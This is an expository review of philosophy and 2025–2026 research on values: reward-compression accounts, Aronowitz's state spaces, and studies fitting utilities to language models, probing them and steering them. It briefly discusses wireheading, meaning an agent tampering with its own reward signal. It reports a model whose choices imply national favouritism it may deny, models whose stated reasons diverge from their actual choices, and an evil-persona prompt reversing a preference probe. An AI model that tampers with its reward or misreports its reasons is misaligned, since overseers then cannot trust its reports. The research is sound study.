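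In their example, someone eats escamoles for the first time. She enjoys them, so she concludes that she values them. Then she hears that they are ant larvae, and her disgust lowers her estimate of how much she values them. Hearing that they are healthy raises the estimate again without any new reward, because she already believes that she values health. She then reflects that she would feel disgust at putting any insect in her mouth, so her disgust is weak evidence about what she values.

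Statisticians call that last step *explaining away*. Suppose that, before feeling any disgust, she thinks there is a 30% chance that she really disvalues escamoles and, independently, a 50% chance that she has an inborn aversion to insects. Either would cause disgust, and nothing else would. The probability of disgust is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%, so feeling it raises the probability that she disvalues escamoles from 30% to 0.3/0.65, or 46%. If she then learns that she has the aversion, that probability falls back to 30%.

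Marcus Hutter and Tom Everitt had already described an idealised agent that learns its values from reward. They mainly wanted to prevent *wireheading*, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal. An agent that treats reward as evidence about its values has no reason to do this, because faking the evidence wouldn't bring about anything it values.

### An object on a screen

Wentworth and Lorell imagine a television showing a bizarre object that they call a *squirgle*. A one-off piece of code generated the video, so although the lights on the screen are physical, they depict nothing in the physical world. A viewer can still recognise the same squirgle from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch she hadn't noticed. The squirgle counts as a thing because the images are consistent enough to compress, and the shortest way to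 describe them is as many views of one object. Without that concept, a viewer would find the next image much harder to predict.

For values, the screen is the stream of reward signals in a person's brain. Her values are a thing exactly to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly describes those signals. This is close to Dennett's test for a real pattern, except that the pattern is in her rewards rather than her behaviour. A reply to one commenter denied that the post treats values as labels people attach to their behaviour afterwards. In the model, a person picks the action with the highest expected utility, averaging over everything she is unsure of, including her own values, so her estimates of her values help to cause her choices.

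This is an unusual kind of fictionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces fictionalism back to Jeremy Bentham, who thought that many things people ordinarily talk about are fictitious, and to Hans Vaihinger's philosophy of the "as if". Gan (2024) notes that some fictionalists only decline to affirm that a way of talking is true, while others also decline to affirm that the things it mentions exist. Wentworth and Lorell deny that values exist out in the world, but they think people can be plainly wrong about them. For example, a man who believes he wants power may discover that he is squeamish about trampling on others to get it, and realise that he always would have been. He has then learned more about values he already had.

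### Telling a change of values from a change of belief

Ageing and having children, by contrast, can change what a person finds rewarding, and the change can last for years. Wentworth and Lorell count this as a real change of values, because the person consistently finds some things rewarding earlier and other things rewarding later.

Compression makes the distinction exact. Suppose a woman finds each of 1,000 meals either rewarding or not, and becomes pregnant halfway through. A simple valuation of foods correctly predicts 95% of the first 500 meals but only 70% of the rest. Recording its mistakes takes about 143 bits for the first half and 441 for the second, 584 in total. A separate valuation for the second half might take 40 bits to state and be right 95% of the time, which would reduce the total to 326. The shorter description is then the one in which her values changed. If the old valuation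 had still been right about 94% of the later meals, recording its mistakes would have taken only 307 bits, and adding a second valuation would have made the description longer.

One commenter objected to the proposal with an example from the AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes rats that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge raised so that they were never short of salt. The rats learned to avoid a lever that signalled a squirt of very salty water into their mouths. When the researchers deprived them of salt, the rats went to the lever at once, before they had tasted salt while deprived. The commenter thought the rats had valued a healthy balance all along, rather than switching from disliking salt to valuing it.

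The reply was that the better description is whichever compresses the rewards more. Suppose a squirt raises a rat's salt level by three units, and the rat's reward is how much closer the squirt brings that level to a target of 10. At a level of 10, the squirt moves the rat three units away from the target, so the reward is −3. At a level of 4, it cuts the distance from six to three, so the reward is +3. A single fixed target explains both rewards without a change in the rat's values.

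This reply answers the commenter's objection, but the experiment raises a harder one. The rats had never been short of salt, so it is difficult to see how they could have learned from past rewards that salt would be good for them if they ran short. Something in their brains must have determined the lever's worth from their bodily state, without waiting for evidence from reward, and a realist would want to know what it was.

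### Three senses in which a value might be real

Another commenter distinguished three ways in which an item in a mental model can be real. It can correspond to something physical, as a belief that there is a dog in the flat does if the dog is there. It can correspond to something in another domain, such as mathematics or the world of the Harry Potter books. Or it can help predict what a person is about to sense, inside or outside her body, much better than chance. The commenter thought the post's title suggested that values are physically real and its analogy suggested that they belong to another domain, but its argument supported only the claim that they are useful for prediction. An item that is only useful for prediction will still seem to the person using the model to correspond to something.

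A reply in defence of the post used the example of an ideal gas. The gas's temperature determines how much the particles' velocities vary, but even someone who knew every velocity could not infer the temperature exactly. With 100 particles, the estimate would typically be off by about 8%, and with 10²² by about one part in a hundred billion. The temperature is still useful for prediction. One can also imagine a fictional world in which the temperature is an exact fact, such as a computer program that stores it and uses it to generate the velocities. Anything useful for prediction can therefore be treated as belonging to some fictional world.

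The temperature example supports realism at least as much as fictionalism, because temperature is abstract but still a cause. If values are like temperature, an experimenter should be able to change a value and see many rewards or choices change together. Inventing a world in which the value is an exact fact adds nothing to that test.

### Rewards that mislead or disappear

Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a television fault. If half the screen turns solid blue, the viewer will think that the television is faulty, not that the squirgle has turned into a blue square. Similarly, people know that drugs tamper with reward, so they can attribute the rush to the drug without concluding that their values have changed.

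But some people say they love the drug. According to one commenter, they differ from people who call it a hack in how they feel when they picture themselves pursuing it. Someone who dislikes that picture, perhaps for social reasons, describes the urge as an intrusion. A person's view of an urge can change within an evening. A man whose allergy pill makes him drowsy may resent the tiredness for an hour, then decide that work can wait and that he wants to sleep.

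The television analogy makes this problem harder to see, because viewers recognise a fault after watching many televisions showing many things, whereas a person has only one stream of rewards. A critic of the earlier post gave the example of someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless when she is ill. She could say that illness distorts her rewards, or that she values singing only while healthy. Both explanations fit every reward signal she has had. The reply was that two people with the same rewards may begin with different assumptions, built into their brains. That may well be true, but it means that rewards alone don't settle what someone values.

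A different commenter imagined a person who loses all her reward signals and receives a controller for programming new ones. She would probably try to restore her old pleasures and dislikes. Her values would then determine her rewards, though they were supposed to be a pattern in those rewards. The reply compared her to an engineer who accidentally wipes a messaging app's database and restores it from a temporary copy. Reward is still the usual source of values, just as the database is still the usual source of the messages. This is a fair point about how people normally learn what they value, but the copy in her head would guide her choices without any reward, and realists use "value" to mean a lasting internal state that does this.

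One commenter agreed that there was a fiction but thought it was the self. On this view, the brain is a real system that pursues reward, and "you" are a narrative it constructs because doing so helps with cooperation, finding mates and long-term planning. The narrative can lead people to do very unrewarding things, such as going on hunger strike. But anything that can keep a person from eating for weeks has a great deal of causal power, so calling the self fictional doesn't remove the need to find whatever in the brain has that power.

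### Aronowitz on how people divide up possibilities

Schroeder identified desire with the reward system, and Wentworth and Lorell look for values in the pattern of its signals. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argued in 2024 that reward can't fully account for people's values, because those values lie partly in how people divide up the possibilities.

Before an agent can use reward to plan, it needs a way of sorting the world into situations and actions, which Aronowitz calls a *state space*. Someone planning tomorrow might ask whether to work or relax, or whether to stay in or go out, and could end up with a different plan depending on the question. Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and became an atheist. Her feelings and conscious thoughts are now secular, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she may choose a different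 meal than if she had asked "spicy or not?" Aronowitz thinks Masha still values aspects of her former life.

Another of Aronowitz's characters, Hamza, always picks the option that he expects to be best for birds. Suppose he needs new windows, the shop stocks equal numbers of four kinds, and his brain would give him these rewards for them:

| Window | Visible coating | Transparent coating |
|---|---|---|
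| Single-pane | 8 | 2 |
| Double-pane | 9 | 3 |

If Hamza divides the windows into single- and double-pane, their average rewards are 5 and 6. He orders double-pane and lets the shop choose the coating, so half the time he gets a window worth only 3. If he divides them by coating, the averages are 8.5 and 2.5, so he orders a visible coating and never gets less than 8. The rewards are the same in both cases, but a neighbour who saw only the orders would think Hamza cared about warmth or quiet in the first case and about birds in the second. Someone who knew only the reward for each window couldn't tell which order he was going to place.

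One could say that Hamza values birds just as much either way and has simply chosen a bad way to sort windows. Aronowitz accepts a similar view for some machines. Robots that trim a hedge maze, walk through it or clear its paths need different maps. An engineer could work out the best map for each robot from its rewards, its surroundings and the amount of computation required. The map would then only reflect what the robot was built to value.

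Aronowitz argues that human divisions differ because many don't come from current rewards. In one experiment, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event had begun. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to press it when someone changed direction, which matches a difference in how the two languages use verbs. Updating every division whenever one's values changed would also take a lot of computation and risk serious errors, so it makes sense for old divisions to persist.

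This is good evidence that rewards don't fix how people divide up the world, but weaker evidence that the divisions are values, since French speakers presumably don't care more about corners. Masha's question might be left over from values she no longer has, though Aronowitz knew of no experiment that had looked for past values in people's present divisions. The argument is stronger when a division affects many choices in the same direction. If Hamza also forgets about birds when he plans his garden and when he gets a cat, calling him ambivalent about birds predicts more of what he does than calling him a bird lover who divides up his window options badly. Aronowitz adds that Hamza could resolve the ambivalence by changing how he divides his options or by caring less about birds, whereas on the reward view only his divisions are at fault.

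### What to look for in a brain

A neuroscientist who accepted Wentworth and Lorell's proposal would look for reward signals and for stored estimates of value that change in response to them. She wouldn't expect to find the values themselves. The estimates should also change, as beliefs do, when a person learns what caused the reward. For example, she could use a drug to make a dull picture pleasant to look at, and tell only half her participants about the drug. If reward signals were equally strong in both groups, the informed group should come to value the picture less than the uninformed group. If they didn't, it would count against the idea that brains treat reward as evidence.

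Wentworth and Lorell also accept that a sceptic would be right if a person's rewards didn't compress well into a consistent valuation, because her beliefs about her values would then refer to nothing. But her stored estimates could still control her choices. If changing one estimate shifted many choices in the expected way, a realist would say that it was one of her values, while Wentworth and Lorell would call it a possibly false belief about her values. Much of their disagreement with realists is about whether to use the word "value" for the stored estimate or for what it estimates.

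Testing Aronowitz's view would also require finding out how the brain sorts situations and actions, which makes research on the brain's map of a task relevant to values. On Aronowitz's view, the distinctions in such a map may be part of what a person cares about, even though people who want different things could share the same map. An experimenter could reward people for weeks for choosing objects by colour, then reward them only for choosing by shape. Participants who kept sorting by colour long after it had stopped affecting their rewards would resemble Masha, especially if the habit also influenced their choices in other tasks. If the distinctions people drew quickly adjusted to whatever was rewarded, Aronowitz's argument would fail for humans, and those distinctions would merely reflect their values, as the robots' maps do.

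## Utility functions fitted to language models, 2025 and 2026

Economists infer utilities from choices. This method suits language models because researchers can put thousands of choices to a model in separate conversations, so that no answer depends on an earlier one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 23 models and concluded that the results suggest "genuine internal utilities", which grow more coherent as models get larger.

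### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two descriptions, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times and in both orders. Since 500 events make 124,750 pairs, a program chose which to ask about, focusing on pairs that seemed close in utility and events it had rarely compared.

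A language model's answers vary, so the researchers fitted utilities that vary too. They used a *Thurstonian* model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the utility of each event x fluctuates around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ uses the bell-shaped normal curve to turn the result into a probability. Suppose the average utilities differ by 1. If both variances are 0.5, the fraction equals 1 and the formula predicts that x will win 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, the fraction is 0.5 and the prediction falls to 69%.

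Models that did better on a standard test of general knowledge made more coherent choices. Random choices would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three events, but the largest models' choices were circular in fewer than 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted choices left out of the fitting more accurately for larger models. In larger models, the utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the average utility of its possible results. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

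Mazeika and colleagues fitted the utility of saving N lives in each country with the formula a ln N + b. If a is 1 for two countries and b is 2.3 higher for the first, then saving one life in the first has the same utility as saving ten in the second, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this method, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones, although the model may deny favouring any country when asked directly.

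Fitting utilities also requires deciding how to treat answers that depend on the order of the options. When two events were close in utility, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever event came first, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% preference, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as indifference. They found that averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. The interpretation is reasonable, since a person who always takes the nearer of two similar apples probably doesn't care which one she gets. But the utilities then describe an average over many answers, and any single answer may still depend on the order.

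### What a probe can show

A utility function can fit an agent's choices well even if nothing inside the agent computes utilities. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also looked inside the models, recording a network's activity as it read about a single event. They then trained a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of that activity, to predict the event's utility. In larger models, the probe's utilities predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices.

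The probe result is more informative than the fit alone. The probe worked on one event at a time, before the network had anything to compare it with, so the network doesn't seem to store a separate answer for each pair, as the device with the look-up table does. But the network's activity also contains a lot of descriptive information about the event. An estate agent can predict a flat's rent from its size, age and location without being told it. A probe could likewise predict utility by adding up descriptive facts, such as how many people an event kills, even if no part of the network encodes how good the event is.

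Mazeika and colleagues retrained one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. In open-ended questions, the retrained model still picked its highest-utility option 30.0% of the time, compared with 36.6% before. This is some evidence that training on forced choices carries over to other choices. But training can alter much of a network at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate a state that holds the utilities. Mazeika and colleagues did not directly change the model's internal activity to see whether its choices changed, as later experiments with a "preference vector" did.

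Other researchers have inferred an internal state from answers alone. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. The models' answers clustered more tightly than people's, and the researchers concluded that models have an internal "value core". A stored set of values could explain the clustering, but so could similar training data or instructions.

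### Strengthening one feature in steps

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar argue in *Incoherent Values?* (2026) that fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is too easy, and that coherent values should also carry over to new cases. If an agent prefers A to B, it should normally still prefer A to B when A has more of what makes it attractive.

To test this, they took events from Mazeika and colleagues' list and made a seven-step "ladder" from each, with the original event in the middle. If the original event were a law protecting a rare bird, the weakest version might only encourage landowners to leave nests alone, and the strongest might ban all building nearby. A language model wrote the ladders, human reviewers picked out faulty ones for revision, and a second language model checked that each step was a clear improvement on the one below. They kept 100 of the 146 ladders.

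The researchers then compared every step of each ladder with the same 30 other events, asking each question ten times in each order. This gave 3,000 series of seven win rates for each model. A series passes if the win rate never falls from one step to the next. For example, 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75%, 90% passes, but it would fail if the fifth figure were 48%.

The table shows results for six models with and without *reasoning*, where a model works through a question in writing before answering. The last two columns show how many series had a statistically clear trend across the seven steps.

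| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

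The models could identify the better of two steps on the same ladder. GPT-5.4 without reasoning chose the higher step 99.0% of the time. Yet in most of its series, at least one step won less often against an outside event than the step below it. This would never happen if a system stored one number for each event and always picked the event with the higher number.

Coherence also didn't rise with size. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the larger GPT-5.4, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, passed 60.0% of the time without reasoning. But developers often train small models to imitate large ones, so comparing sizes within a family doesn't isolate the effect of size.

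The pass rate is hard to interpret by itself, because a model whose choices didn't depend on the steps would have seven equal win rates and pass every time. With reasoning, 80.1% of the series from Claude Opus 4.6 passed but only 58.0% had a clear trend, so at least 22% passed without one. A series without a clear trend isn't necessarily incoherent, since a model might prefer even a weak law protecting birds to a kayak every time. But reasoning made clear trends rarer in all six models, so some of the improvement in pass rates may come from flatter series.

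A series can also fail the test because of a small reversal. On average across 16 model configurations, a curve that never falls (or never rises) explained 93% of the variation in win rates, but only 59.5% of the series passed. The models seem to respond to the strength of an outcome in roughly the right way, but less consistently than they would if a stored utility determined their choices.

Failure rates also varied by subject. With reasoning, models passed on average 89% of the time for events about life and species, but only 39% for events about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training text. If so, there may be something like a stable ranking for some subjects but not for others.

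### One noisy ranking or several

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether any single ranking could produce a model's choices if the only other influence were random noise. Suppose a model picks joke A over joke B 70% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time. If one ranking lies behind these choices, A must be further ahead of C than B is, so the model should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. This condition is called *strong stochastic transitivity*. In symbols, if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least ½, then

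P(A over C) ≥ the larger of P(A over B) and P(B over C)

If the model picks A over C only 60% of the time, it misses the condition by 20 percentage points, even though most of its choices fit the order A, B, C.

Chawla and colleagues had seven models compare every pair of items within each of four sets of 50. The models judged which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. In nearly every case, their choices fell short of fitting a single ranking by more, on average, than chance variation around that ranking would produce. Holding the wording and the order of the options fixed did not remove the excess.

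However, strong stochastic transitivity assumes that every item is equally noisy, but Mazeika and colleagues' formula gives each event its own variance. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 9, 0.5 and 0.5. The formula then predicts that A beats B 63% of the time, B beats C 84% of the time, and A beats C only 74% of the time. These figures violate the condition even though they come from a single ranking in which A's utility fluctuates a lot.

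A Thurstonian utility can't produce a full cycle of preferences, because the item with the higher average always wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found such a cycle in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But the average shortfall counts cycles and milder violations together, so it doesn't show how often a Thurstonian utility would fail to fit the choices.

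Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several rankings and draws one at random each time it answers. If it draws equally often from ABC, BCA and CAB, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A committee of three members with those rankings would produce the same cycle by majority vote. On most of the tasks and models, the mixture of rankings predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

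The next table shows the effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking accounts for all the choices and 3 if three rankings are equally common. The effective number for human answers to the moral dilemmas was 2.57, based on three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%. The most common human ranking gave priority to children and pregnant women, and the second most common gave priority to doctors, executives and people who were obeying the law.

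| Model | Moral dilemmas | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A single ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the moral dilemmas, but those choices still violated the transitivity condition more than equal noise allows. So a mix of rankings can't explain all of the inconsistency, and unequal noise may explain some of it.

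The results on factual questions make it harder to interpret the mixtures as values. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. DeepSeek-R1 14B's most common ranking put it 41st among the 50 cities, while two others, with a combined weight of 41%, put it third. Since Denver has only one population, those rankings must reflect confused knowledge. Some of the rankings behind a model's moral choices might also reflect unstable associations rather than competing moral outlooks.

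A model's choices can be coherent without reflecting its values. Gemma 4 31B's choices fit a single ranking of cities by population, but that doesn't show that it wants cities to be large. A coherent preference ranking of events could likewise come from a stable judgement, such as which events people would call better, even if the model wants none of them.

### Two ways to ask for a price

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested the consistency of preference judgments expressed in dollars. They gave six models a short description of a traveller's or tenant's priorities and asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one of two offers would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

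If the value of an offer is what the item is worth minus its price, a model's answers about what two items are worth should agree with its answer about what price change would make the two offers equally good. Suppose a model's answers are that a woman would pay up to $420 for flight A, which costs $360, and up to $500 for flight B, which costs $400. She would then gain $60 from A and $100 from B, so B's price would have to rise by $40 to make her indifferent. If the model's direct answer is that B's price would have to fall by $20, the two answers differ by $60 and imply opposite preferences.

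Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times and fitted a utility function to the average answers. They divided the questions into nine groups, each with its own description and kind of purchase. In all nine groups, no utility function could fit the answers of five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For Qwen 3.6 27B, no utility function could fit the answers in four of the groups. The typical error after fitting was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels.

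The models' answers to the two kinds of question differed significantly in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model, and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 12.5%. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people's preferences between bets can also reverse when they price the bets instead of choosing between them. Ford and colleagues did not put their questions to people, so their results don't show whether models are less consistent than people are. The models were also estimating what somebody else would pay, so their inconsistency is a reason to distrust those estimates, but it is little evidence about whether a model has values of its own.

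### The reasons models give

A model's explanation of a choice is a third kind of evidence, along with its choices and its internal activity. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models from four families to choose between two options and name the feature that mattered most. In one version, the options were drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability.

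One study used a model's earlier choices to fit a weight for each feature. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1, and drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy but one level worse on safety. Drug A's total advantage is then 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The study's formula converts this into a 62% chance of choosing A, with efficacy as the main reason for the choice.

The weights predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the feature the model named matched the one the weights identified only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches may be harmless, since two features can contribute almost equally and the weights are estimates. Even so, a model's choices can have an orderly basis that is missing from its explanations. The result resembles the experiments on choice blindness, in which people gave confident reasons for choices they hadn't made.

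Freedman and Toni call this pattern "superficial belief", drawing on Schwitzgebel's view that to believe something is to have a certain pattern of dispositions. The pattern supports attributing priorities to a model but does not show what produces them.

### Offering preferred outcomes as a prize

All these studies collected judgements or choices. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model would also work harder for an outcome it had ranked highly. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The outcomes were policies, or numbers of lives saved among people of different religions, people of different nationalities, and animals of different species. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least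 88.9% for every model and type of outcome.

Next, each model wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The instructions described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did every task twice, once for an outcome it had ranked in the top third and once for an outcome it had ranked in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which work was better, without seeing the promised outcome.

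The researchers also tested whether anything else in the instructions could change the quality of the work. The table shows how often the judges preferred the first version in each comparison, excluding ties.

| Comparison | Win rate for the first version | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
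| "You are a world-class" writer against "a skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the appeal for effort improved the work in 25 of them. Incident reports were also 66 words longer on average with the appeal, but less than two words longer with a preferred outcome, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval is consistent with a small effect of preferred outcomes, but not with one close to the effect of the appeal.

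Zhou and Ackerman checked several other explanations. If the preferred outcomes were not attractive enough, larger differences in utility should have produced larger differences in quality, but they didn't. The models did no better work when told it could save 1,000 human lives than in a competition with no stated prize. Letting them reason before writing essays made no difference. The models were not already doing their best, because an appeal for effort produced clearly better work than the ordinary instructions did, while a preferred outcome produced no improvement over those instructions.

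The result for harmful outcomes is harder to interpret. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and removed outright refusals before judging the work. The remaining work was worse than work for no stated cause, as one would expect from a reluctant helper. The models may therefore have an aversion to harm that affects their work but that the fitted utilities didn't measure. Refusal training may also make harmful words disrupt a model's writing, even if the model has no concern for what the sponsor will do.

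Other behaviour may follow the rankings more closely. Zhou and Ackerman describe a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. Giving advice and refusing requests are more like choosing between outcomes than writing a good essay is. The utilities may therefore describe how a model evaluates outcomes when a question calls for it, and have little influence on its other behaviour.

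### Whether a value has to motivate effort

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that this method of fitting utilities does not detect desires that motivate models the way equivalent preferences might motivate animals. Whether it detects values depends on what something must do to count as a value.

An internal state can control choices without affecting effort. The device that stores ten numbers can't try harder, but its numbers still cause all 45 of its choices. Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers seem to want sunshine although they can't do anything to get it. But the language models were able to do better work, and did so in response to the appeals for effort but not to the prospect of a preferred outcome. We would doubt that a person cared about saving 1,000 lives if she ranked it above nearly everything else but put no more effort than usual into an essay that might save them.

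De Font Reaulx defines a basic value as something that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. The fitted utilities do not meet this definition, because larger differences in utility did not produce better work. Hausman's definition of a preference is easier to meet, because it requires only a ranking of options that takes everything relevant into account. A model could rank outcomes this way without wanting to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

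This experiment is especially relevant to interpretationists because it adds to the behaviour that an interpretation must cover. Saying that the model wants to save lives fits its forced choices but not its essays. An interpretation that fits both is that the model ranks outcomes when asked and works about as hard as it is instructed to.

Ranking and effort can also be separated in animals. With the orbitofrontal cortex switched off, Gore and colleagues' rats still responded faster for larger rewards but chose between rewards less well. By contrast, Zhou and Ackerman's models made orderly choices but put no extra effort into what they ranked higher. If different mechanisms can produce ranking and effort, a model could have a real internal state that controls its choices without having a mechanism that makes it work harder for what it ranks highly.

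Another possible explanation is that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, in which case even a strong desire for the prize would have given them no reason to work harder. Their response to harmful causes doesn't settle this, because the wording alone could have produced it. Højmark and colleagues' method of changing beliefs by training on invented documents could test whether disbelief was the cause. One copy of a model would be trained on documents saying that sponsors of writing competitions always deliver the prize, and another on documents saying that they never do. If only the first copy wrote better for the outcomes it preferred, disbelief would explain why the original prizes didn't improve the models' writing.

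## Internal states that steer language models' choices, 2026

Mazeika and colleagues could read utilities from a language model's internal activity, but they did not test whether the model's choices depended on that activity. In 2026 several groups tested this by changing the activity directly, much as neuroscientists had done in monkeys with an electric current.

### How probes and steering work

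A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers, and each of its activations contains 5,376 numbers.

To train a linear probe, researchers collect many texts for which they already know some quantity, such as a fitted utility. They record the activation at one layer and one token of each text. A standard fitting procedure then finds the weights w and the constant b for which

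prediction = w · x + b

comes closest to the known quantities. Here x is the activation, and the dot means multiplying each of its numbers by the matching weight and adding up the results. If activations had only two numbers, a probe with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0.5 would turn the activation (3, 1) into 6 − 1 + 0.5 = 5.5. A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training texts by accident, so researchers judge it by its predictions for other texts.

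The probe's weights also define a direction. Steering adds a multiple of this direction to the activation while the model is running, and the later layers use the altered activation. Adding 0.2 times the weights changes (3, 1) to (3.4, 0.8), which raises the probe's prediction from 5.5 to 6.5. The prediction always rises because the direction comes from the probe's own weights. The model's choices will change only if the later layers use this part of the activation. If they don't, steering will leave the choices unchanged, just as overwriting the ten idle totals would in the device that has the look-up table.

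Researchers can also find a direction without fitting a probe. They average the activations for each of two sets of texts, such as happy stories and sad ones, and subtract one average from the other.

### Recognising a value and having one

A probe that detects the concept of equality in a model does not show whether the model values equality. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ten value concepts, including equality, curiosity, patriotism and rest, in six small open models. Each probe learned to predict GPT-4o's scores for how strongly each word of a passage related to the concept. The training passages discussed the values in the abstract, but the probes also responded to stories that illustrated a value without naming it. In one story for curiosity, children spent hours deciphering a diary they had found in an attic.

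These results concern what the models can represent rather than what they care about, since someone who dislikes patriotism can still recognise it in a speech. But when a model had to choose between two actions, steering it towards a value also made it more likely to choose the action that fitted that value. For curiosity, that action might be searching for treasure instead of going home safely.

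Steering did not change the models' judgements about whether an abstract passage was relevant to a value. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may serve as stable anchors. They also note that the models had found nearly all these passages clearly relevant or clearly irrelevant, whereas the other tests left out clear-cut cases. That alone could explain the different result, since steering that raises a probability from 50% to 73% would raise one of 99% only to 99.6%.

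Changing an internal state can change an agent's choice even if that state is not one of the agent's values, so realists cannot treat the effect on choices alone as proof that they have found a value. Similarly, a person who has just read a stirring passage about courage may pick the braver option in the next question without valuing courage any more than before. The internal activity that accompanies a model's unsteered choices is a better place to look for its values.

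### The preference vector

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) showed a model two tasks at a time and let it choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary chatbot requests, competition maths problems and harmful requests. They used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit a utility to each task, then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the model's activation at the marker that closes the user's message. They call the probe's weights the *preference vector*.

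The paper sets three conditions for an evaluative representation, which encodes how good something is for the model. The representation must predict what the model prefers across tasks and contexts. Its response to a task must change when the model's preference for that task changes, and steering along it must change what the model chooses.

The probe predicted preferences for new tasks well, with correlations to the fitted utilities of 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers left a whole topic, such as coding, out of training, the correlations for that topic's tasks were still 0.83 and 0.87. A probe trained on a *text encoder*, a separate model that represents what a text is about, did worse in every case. Topic and wording therefore explain some of the probe's success, but probably not all of it.

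The researchers tested whether the probe's readings follow the model's preferences by changing Gemma's *persona*, the character it plays in a conversation. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and supplied an answer that carried out each request. They read the probe at the end of each answer, once with Gemma's default persona, the helpful Assistant, and once with a prompt telling Gemma to be Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty. The table shows the probe's score for harmful requests minus its score for harmless ones.

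| Probe trained on | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |
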